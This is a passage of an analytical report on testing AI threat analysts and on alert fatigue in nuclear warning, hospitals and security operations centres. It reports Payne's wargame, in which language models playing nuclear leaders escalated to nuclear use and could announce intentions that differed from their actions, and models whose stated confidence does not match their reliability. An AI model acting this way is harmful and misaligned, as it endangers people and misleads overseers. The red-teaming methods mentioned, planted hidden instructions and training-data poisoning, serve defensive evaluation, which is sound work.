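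A model's internal activity may also indicate its reliability better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this activity carries a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, and that the signal is almost unrelated to stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal greatly reduced calibration error in every model tested. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies selling a model as an online service often don't give.

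None of these experiments used threat evidence. They give reason to distrust a stated confidence of 90% until someone has tested it in actual threat flagging, but they can't show how much to adjust it.

### Forecasting contests

Tests on real events come closer to the work of an AI analyst. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between AI programs (bots) and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The points are 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. A 0.26-point gap means the professionals' probability was typically about 0.3% higher in relative terms, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, or about 22%.

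Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark, which compares models with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but it makes a fair point that short-term questions limit what these contests can show.

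Such testing is severely limited for rare attacks. In Metaculus's spring round, about a third of the yes-or-no questions resolved as yes, and all of the questions resolved within months. They covered topics like Tesla's quarterly deliveries, where forecasters can consult past figures. By contrast, an attack may have no precedent, and the attacker will try to hide it.

The Brier score also barely separates a 1% forecast from a 0.1% one, although only the first is above the 0.2% threshold for warning commanders. If no attack comes, the two forecasts score 0.0001 and 0.000001, a difference that would be negligible once averaged with the scores on ordinary questions.

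Good average calibration can also hide errors on important subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched what happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An operator should therefore test calibration separately for each type of threat.

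### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, including one for each model against a copy of itself. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

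At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. A model's action reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because a rule randomly made some actions more extreme than the player intended.

The results provide little evidence about how well AI can judge a warning, because the models played leaders, not analysts. None had to decide whether a satellite had detected a missile or a sunlit cloud. The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and a side could win by gaining enough territory. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the research "proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo". That claim is too strong for 21 games played under those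 rules. Payne accepts that the sample is too small for robust statistics on every finding, and says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

Two of the results suggest tests for an AI analyst. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. An operator could isolate its effect by giving an AI analyst the same evidence twice, once with a note that the commander must decide in five minutes. The deadline is not evidence about the threat, so the analyst should give the same probability of a threat both times.

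Payne also found that models could describe a danger without allowing for it in their forecasts. In one game, Claude wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. Another of his examples, in which Gemini predicted a nuclear threat and the game ended in all-out war, is weaker because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and the accident rule escalated that to all-out war. A reviewer can check for the same fault by comparing the number in a report with the risks described beside it.

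### Testing without a real attack

Recordings of past false alarms make useful tests, but a language model's training data probably includes accounts of Stanislav Petrov, and the model may recognise the 1983 alarm from the five missiles alone. The testers should therefore change the places, dates and numbers. They also need to pair each recording with a case in which the early evidence looks much the same but the attack is real, because a system that dismisses every warning would get a perfect score on false alarms alone.

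The attacks for the twins have to be simulated. Engineers can add an artificial missile to an ordinary night of satellite data and see whether the system finds it. But the software may learn to recognise the simulator, perhaps because its rocket flames flicker too regularly, and then miss a real missile. Simulations also include only the attacks that engineers have thought of. The test data must stay off the live network, because in November 1979 simulated attack data reached NORAD's live warning system and caused a false alarm.

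An adversary will look for the cases the engineers left out, so some of the testers should play the adversary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends simulated attacks on both the AI and the people operating it. For example, the testers might plant a document containing hidden instructions to the AI, or slip misleading examples into its training data. They should try to make a dangerous ship look harmless, and also a harmless ship look dangerous, since an enemy might want to provoke an embarrassing boarding. Their success rate doesn't predict an enemy's, but each success reveals a weakness. After the engineers fix it, the testers need to try new attacks.

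### What a clean record proves

A system that raises no false alarms in 300 independent trials with harmless data could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1%. A system with a 1% rate has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of completing all 300 trials without a false alarm, so 1% is roughly the highest rate consistent with that record at the usual 95% confidence level.

After *n* trials with no errors, the highest error rate consistent with the record is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free trials. One false alarm in 300 trials would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

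According to Hayes, the main American ground station for infrared satellites detects 6 to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift. If a system wrongly classed even 1% of harmless launches as attacks, a station detecting 20 such launches per shift would get about one false warning every five shifts.

The rule also applies to misses, so a system that catches all of 20 simulated attacks might still miss 14% of such attacks. The trials must also be independent, because 300 copies of the same sunlit cloud, each with a little noise added, are closer to one trial than to 300.

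### Recording errors

An operator can't count errors until it has defined them. Under the American instruction SI 534-16, a "false report" is one that a unit releases about a missile event that didn't occur or didn't meet the release criteria. A "mission failure" is an event that met the criteria but for which no operator released a report. Both definitions depend on written criteria, so two people reading the same log should reach the same count.

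They don't measure danger, however. A report of a harmless test launch is correct if the launch met the criteria. And if the criteria depend on what the sensors detect, a missile that no sensor detected may not count as a mission failure, even though the system missed it. An operator should record separately whether people followed the rules and whether the system was right about the threat.

The instruction also provides for regular reports on ten measures of performance, but the released copy leaves out the measures themselves. Hayes suggests they may include the time from detection to report, the time a second kind of sensor needs to confirm the detection, and the time left before impact. A system could do well on all these measures of speed and still be wrong much of the time, so the error counts belong in the same report.

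A single accuracy figure is not enough. Nazir and Imtiaz mention an Indian officer's claim that an AI targeting system was 94% accurate, and infer that one strike in seventeen may be wrong. That inference holds only if the 94% refers to strikes. If it refers to all the objects the system examined, it is as poor a guide to how many strikes are wrong as overall accuracy is to how many flags are wrong in border screening.

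For each case, the operator should keep:

- the evidence available at the time and the estimate based on it
- the threshold then in force, and the versions of the software and prompt
- what people did in response, and when
- what turned out to be true, and how anybody found out

The system should lock each estimate before the outcome is known, so that nobody can change it afterwards. Some cases should be recorded as "unresolved". For example, if a smuggler sees a patrol boat and turns back, officers will find nothing even though the flag was correct, and a careless clerk will record a false alarm.

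### Why the record leaves out most misses

Because misses often stay hidden, an agency's own records can make its catch rate look much too high. Suppose 100 of a million travellers are dangerous. The system flags 60 of them, and inspectors find evidence against 48 of those. Two of the 40 it misses are discovered later, when police arrest them for something else. The agency now knows of 50 dangerous travellers, 48 of whom the system flagged, so it may announce a catch rate of 96% when the true rate is 60%.

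Inspecting a random sample of unflagged travellers would remove this bias, but slowly. A sample of 10,000 would contain a dangerous traveller less than half the time, and would put 10,000 mostly innocent people through an inspection. The agency would learn more from the same number of inspections by sampling heavily just below the threshold and lightly elsewhere, then weighting the results to match the whole population. It can also estimate the miss rate directly by sending its own staff through with false papers, though only for the tricks the staff know.

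Missile warning has an advantage here because countries test missiles often and some announce the launches. An operator can compare known launches with its system's reports to measure how often the system misses an ordinary peacetime launch. But an enemy planning a surprise attack would try to look different.

### Risk frameworks and fail-safe reviews

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that five US defence and nuclear bodies write a standard framework for assessing AI in nuclear systems. The Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command would then use it to test how often a model invents facts when given data like those it would meet in service, and to observe how the model works with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Both tests are better than public benchmarks, whose questions have little in common with a missile warning.

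The memo is much vaguer about what happens after the tests. It sets no pass mark and doesn't call for separate limits on false alarms and misses. Without these, a dangerous system could be thoroughly documented and still enter service. Strategic Command would also help judge systems it wants to use. It should take part because it understands the work best, but someone else needs the power to reject a system.

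Fail-safe reviews would supply some of that independence. These are periodic, independent reviews of how well a country's nuclear and related systems guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that tests can adequately validate them. She also warns that keeping a human in charge means less if that person relies on an AI's assessment. She wants AI-informed reviews in every country with nuclear weapons.

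Such a review can look for problems that tests of one program would miss, such as two warning systems that depend on the same model. A review every few years suits a radar but is too infrequent for an AI model, which may change several times between reviews. The old version's calibration record is weak evidence of how well the new one is calibrated.

The two proposals would work better together. The operator could run the framework's tests before every change to the model or prompt, while the independent reviewers keep a secret set of test cases and have access to the full error log. A new version could also run beside the old one for a while without sending any flags. The reviewers could then study the cases where the two versions disagree, which are few enough for people to read and more likely than most to contain an error.

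## Keeping people responsive after many false alarms

Even a well-tested system fails if the people who receive its flags no longer act on them. The guard in the first section had this problem when he finished his tea before checking the forty-first diver alarm. A different guard might trust the sensors so much that he never looks at the water while they are silent. Either guard could let a diver through, but they need different remedies. Reducing the number of alarms would probably help the first guard but could make the second one worse.

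### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means taking no precautions while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should lower compliance because they make an alarm less informative, while misses should lower reliance because they make silence less informative, which leads people to keep watching for themselves. Excessive reliance is therefore most likely when a system seldom misses a threat, or when nobody notices its misses.

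In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students steered a drifting target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no help, and three groups had an automated voice that alerted them to failures. The voice was perfect for the first of these three groups, raised 32 false alarms along with 40 true ones for the second, and missed 32 of 40 failures for the third. After a true alarm, students with the perfect voice or the one that missed failures reacted in about 0.4 seconds. Those who had heard many false alarms took 1.7 seconds, longer than the 0.9 seconds taken by students with no help.

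False alarms also lowered reliance, which the simple theory doesn't predict. The voice that raised false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge while the voice was silent. But even then they steered worse than students with the perfect voice, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had already seen a similar shift of attention by tracking people's eyes.

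*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) found the same asymmetry in 60 students who searched blurred images for the digit 3. A red cue meant "threat" and a green one "no threat". Students relied on green cues when 95% of red cues were correct but not at all when only 75% were, although 90% of green cues were correct in both cases. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no significant effect on how readily students followed the red ones. Students would have scored better by obeying the cues and ignoring the images, so they trusted the system too little.

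People therefore respond slowly when a system with many false alarms sounds, and they waste attention when it is silent. In these experiments, false alarms made people watch more rather than become complacent. But the target or failure was present in half of the trials, and students learned after each trial whether they had been right. Missile warning crews may never see an attack or learn of a miss, so their experience doesn't teach them to keep watching when the system is silent.

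### Hospital monitors

Hospitals have some of the most detailed data on alert fatigue, because bedside monitors can log every alarm. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports 2,558,760 alarms from 461 intensive care patients in 31 days. Most were silent messages, but 187 a day sounded at each bed, about one every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms the researchers checked, 88.8% were false. Even among 168 true alarms for one dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

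These figures count the alarms staff face but don't measure how staff respond. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They timed how long nurses took to reach or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm, then compared this with how many alarms had needed no action in the previous two hours. The table gives the response times from their statistical model.

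| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

This pattern is consistent with alert fatigue, but the sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse busy with another patient may answer late and also leave a loose sensor sounding for longer, which would produce the same pattern without fatigue.

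Some of the delay may also reflect good judgement. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports an average response time of seven minutes for bedside alarms, but under one minute for those that needed action. Nurses evidently know a good deal about which patients are in danger. Still, a low average can include a rare fatal delay. In a case that became public in 2010, a patient died after several low heart rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing.

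Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found that staff in three Swedish emergency departments kept responding quickly to the most serious alarms even when alarms were frequent. Across 396,011 alarms in two months, staff typically confirmed severe ones within 11 seconds and less severe ones within 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of less than a second for severe alarms, but about 21 seconds for the others. These times measure how quickly staff confirmed an alarm, not how quickly they examined the patient. Staff also have another reason to reach severe alarms first, because those sound until somebody presses a button at the bedside, whereas less severe ones stop if the readings return to normal.

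### Tornadoes, aircraft and air raids

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false, and researchers disagree about whether this makes people ignore warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and injuries 14–32% higher. The study didn't observe whether anyone ignored a warning, so the link to behaviour is an inference.

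For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people, within a month of a real warning, what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to shelter, but they didn't seem to know that their warnings were less reliable. Almost 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false alarms. If false alarms changed their behaviour, it wasn't through a conscious estimate of how common false alarms were. The researchers urge significant caution about the result.

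Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm ratio didn't predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. These surveys may have had trouble detecting an effect. The average county ratio was about 88%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. A county with only two warnings can reach 100% by chance, so the ratio is a noisy measure of what residents have experienced.

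A study of air traffic controllers gives clearer evidence against a general cry-wolf effect. In 2009, a team led by Christopher Wickens examined 495 alerts about possible mid-air conflicts at US control centres, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the team found no sign that they ignored more true alerts or responded to them later. Because controllers were already watching both aircraft, they were often able to change an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

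Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 air-raid alerts using location data from 17 million mobile devices. At first people moved quickly after an alert, but they responded less as the war went on. The researchers report that neither better sheltering habits nor the accuracy of the alerts explains the decline. Ipsos (2023), a polling company that employed one of the researchers, says that responses to the alerts prevented 35–45% of casualties in the first months. That figure relies on an estimate of how many casualties there would have been without the alerts, so it is much less certain than the phone movements.

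An air-raid alert can be correct and still seem useless to most people who receive it if the missile lands 50 kilometres away. People can therefore develop alert fatigue even when the system makes few errors, and reducing false alarms won't eliminate it. Warning smaller areas may help if the operator can predict where the missile will land.

### Cybersecurity teams

Corporate security analysts face a similar stream of alerts about possible intrusions, many with harmless causes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security centre six cases based on real alarms from that centre. In one case, the centre's own scheduled scan for weaknesses had triggered the alarm. The analysts correctly decided whether an alarm was true or false 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified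 the actual cause.

The study suggests that experienced staff often recognise a familiar kind of false alarm without working out what caused it. This saves time, but they could dismiss an intrusion that an attacker has made to look like the scheduled scan. The analysts' confidence didn't indicate how accurate their explanations were, so a supervisor couldn't find the weak explanations by asking who felt unsure. The study didn't measure fatigue, and 12 people at one centre can't represent the whole industry.

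Moosmann and colleagues also cite a 2019 study that argued that false positives had no significant impact on operations at the security centres it examined. This may be true where analysts can dismiss a routine false alarm in seconds, but it would be a poor guide to alarms that take an hour to investigate.

### Why the findings conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what people must do when an alarm sounds and what they can see for themselves.

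| Setting | Cost of responding | What people can check | Effect of many alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | A radio instruction | Both aircraft on the screen | No sign of slower responses to true alerts |
| Children's hospital | A walk to the room | Little from outside the room | Slower responses, perhaps partly from workload |
| Tornado warnings | An interrupted evening | Often the storm itself | Studies disagree |
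| Air raids in Ukraine | A trip to shelter, often at night | Usually nothing | Weaker responses as the war went on |

A false alarm can seem fair when people can see the reason for it. Many of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed thought a tornado warning could be justified even if no tornado came. By contrast, the nurses in Philadelphia received a text message with a room number and the word "monitor", which didn't tell them what was wrong.

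The time since the last real event probably matters too. Bonafide and colleagues suspected that nurses would answer a patient's alarms faster after rescuing that patient earlier in the shift, but had too few such cases to test this. Many of the tornado interviews took place soon after a tornado, when people may have taken warnings unusually seriously. Missile warning combines several unfavourable conditions: the most forceful responses have extremely serious consequences, a duty officer can't check a warning by looking outside, and nobody on the shift has ever seen a real attack.

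### Israel in 1973 and 2023

In spring 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt might soon attack. The chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness and called up some reservists, at a cost usually estimated at tens of millions of dollars. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had thought war unlikely, and no attack came. When Egyptian and Syrian forces massed that autumn, Zeira's branch again judged war unlikely. Israel began to mobilise its reserves on a large scale only on the morning of 6 October, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

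The false alarm probably weakened the case for calling up reservists again on uncertain evidence, because it made mobilisation look expensive and Zeira look reliable. But it can't explain why his branch expected no war, because the branch already held that view before the spring alert. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, mainly blamed a fixed belief that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't attack without Egypt. Egypt also disguised its preparations as an exercise, after holding several harmless ones.

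Harmless exercises make the next build-up less alarming, and an analyst should allow for that. If only one build-up in 20 leads to war, "probably another exercise" is a correct judgement. But a 5% chance of invasion would justify cancelling leave and preparing to call up reservists, even if it didn't justify a full mobilisation.

The night before Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence noticed several unusual signs, including dozens of Israeli SIM cards becoming active there. Similar activations had happened before without an attack. According to the army's inquiries, published from February 2025, officers found harmless explanations for the signs, and commanders discussed them during the night but did not put the border forces on full alert.

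The inquiries give more weight to the army's long-held beliefs. The army assumed that Hamas was deterred and preferred calm, and it had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault but considered it unrealistic. It also relied heavily on the border barrier and its sensors, with few troops behind them. In Meyer's terms, this was excessive reliance, and earlier false alarms don't explain it.

In both years, earlier false signs seem to have reinforced an existing belief. It is hard to conclude more from two failures. A fair test would also include cases where a government had several false alarms and still responded well to a real attack, but histories of intelligence failure naturally leave those out.

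### Limiting, grading and grouping alerts

Limiting the alerts each person receives can help a team catch more threats. Suppose a team receives 1,000 flags a week, 10 of them real, and properly investigates half of the flags. It catches 5 threats. If the operator raises the threshold so that the team receives 200 flags, 8 of them real, and the team properly investigates 90%, it catches about 7. But if it properly investigates only 60%, it catches fewer than 5. The operator should therefore measure what share of flags the team investigates properly before and after the change.

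A fixed limit also lets an attacker hide by causing enough false flags to reach it. Flags above the limit should go to another person or wait in a queue, and the system should alert a supervisor when the limit is reached.

Trials in hospitals have had mixed results. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* reports that responses in two intensive care units were no faster after a programme to reduce fatigue. Excluding the slowest responses, the average was already two to three seconds, so there was little room for improvement. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, nurses with a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits more often than a control group did. Repeated alarms also became less common and responses faster, but the researchers measured those changes against the same nurses' earlier performance, which makes them harder to attribute to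 the tool.

Grading alarms by severity seems promising, given how quickly the Swedish staff confirmed the most severe ones. But the higher grades become less useful if too many alarms are moved into them. The hospital that Drew and colleagues studied had turned on the sound for five kinds of heart-rhythm alarm that the manufacturer had set as silent messages. Each change may have seemed prudent, since nobody wants to be responsible for silencing an alarm that mattered. An operator can counter this by limiting the share of alerts in the top grade, so that anyone who wants to promote one kind has to demote another.

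Stating the probability of a threat is a finer way to grade alerts. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. False alarms made people less willing to follow the advice, though Lim and colleagues note that lowering the false-alarm ratio didn't significantly affect compliance. Adding a probability helped, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. When an alert gives a 20% probability, people can expect four in five such alerts to be false alarms, so a false alarm needn't seem like a failure of the system.

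Grouping duplicates removes alerts that add no information. In the children's hospital, one patient's equipment produced 1,430 of the 5,070 alarms. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors sound for one common rhythm problem only when it starts and ends, not throughout. But software may merge two separate threats into one. The first missile's alert must not hide a second missile on a similar path, so the system should alert people again whenever the number, place or severity of threats changes.

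Showing the reason for an alert should help people dismiss false alarms quickly and take true ones seriously. A nurse can learn far more from "Heart rate 38 for 20 seconds, strong signal" than from "monitor". The reason needs to include evidence a person can check. Some of the security analysts complained of missing information even though they had all the necessary tools, so they may have needed someone to show them the right record.

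### AI triage and automation bias

In AI triage, software investigates flags, then ranks or closes them before anyone sees them. Chowdhury and Tanvir (January 2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested a simpler form, which gives analysts a calibrated probability and a recommendation that weighs the harm of a missed attack against that of a false alarm. They treated a missed attack as ten times as bad, which puts the threshold at about 9%. They compared this with a 50% threshold, using two standard detection models on a public set of network records.

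| Detection model and threshold | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Logistic regression, 9% | 2,286 | 20,396 |
| Random forest, 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Random forest, 9% | 77 | 18,007 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated their analysts and propose a trial with 40 people for later. The simulated analysts escalate every alert above a fixed threshold, so the experiment shows how a lower threshold changes the error counts, but not whether a better display changes human behaviour. They also report that showing raw confidence scores increases misses, but this follows from their assumption that analysts who see such scores will wait for 70% confidence before escalating. An extra rule to escalate uncertain alerts, those between 45% and 55%, has no effect because these alerts are already above the 9% threshold.

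Simulated analysts also don't tire. With the lower threshold, they handle 50–57% more false alarms as carefully as before. On these records, fatigue would cancel the benefit only if it undid nearly all the extra detections, partly because more than half of the standard test records are attacks. Attacks are a far smaller share of traffic on real networks, so we can't infer much from this result about how tired staff would cope there.

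If triage does cut the number of false alarms that people see, it may produce the opposite problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance of this kind as a recognised source of bad outcomes. It can lead someone to act on a false flag, as when the analyst accepted a chatbot's account of the Chinese ship's cargo, or to overlook a threat because the computer didn't flag it. Fatigue and automation bias can also occur together. The students who heard the voice that raised false alarms responded slowly to true alarms but still agreed with about a third of the false ones.

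AI triage makes overlooked threats particularly hard to notice because nobody looks at the flags it closes. Suppose a team receives 5,000 flags a month, 20 of them real, and catches 12 because it is too tired to investigate everything properly. The operator adds AI triage, which closes 4,700 flags, including 5 real ones. The team investigates the remaining 300 much more carefully and catches 14 of the 15 real threats. It now catches two more threats than before, even though triage discarded 5.

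Now suppose attackers learn what the software tends to close, and it discards 10 of the 20 real threats. The team catches 9 or 10, fewer than it did without the software. But about 3% of the flags the staff see are real, compared with 0.4% before triage, so they have good reason to think the system works well.

The operator can add made-up threats to the incoming flags and count how many the AI closes, much as artificial missiles are used to test warning software. Airport X-ray systems already test human screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into pictures of ordinary bags. This also gives the screeners threats to find during a long shift when every real bag is harmless. The software should tell the screener about the test as soon as she responds, and the fake weapon must never appear on anyone else's screen.

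Some analysts should also assess a share of the flags before they see the AI's verdict. If their independent judgements are getting worse, they are losing the skill needed to catch the AI's mistakes. The operator should check their explanations as well as their decisions, since the security analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study made correct decisions far more often than they could explain them.
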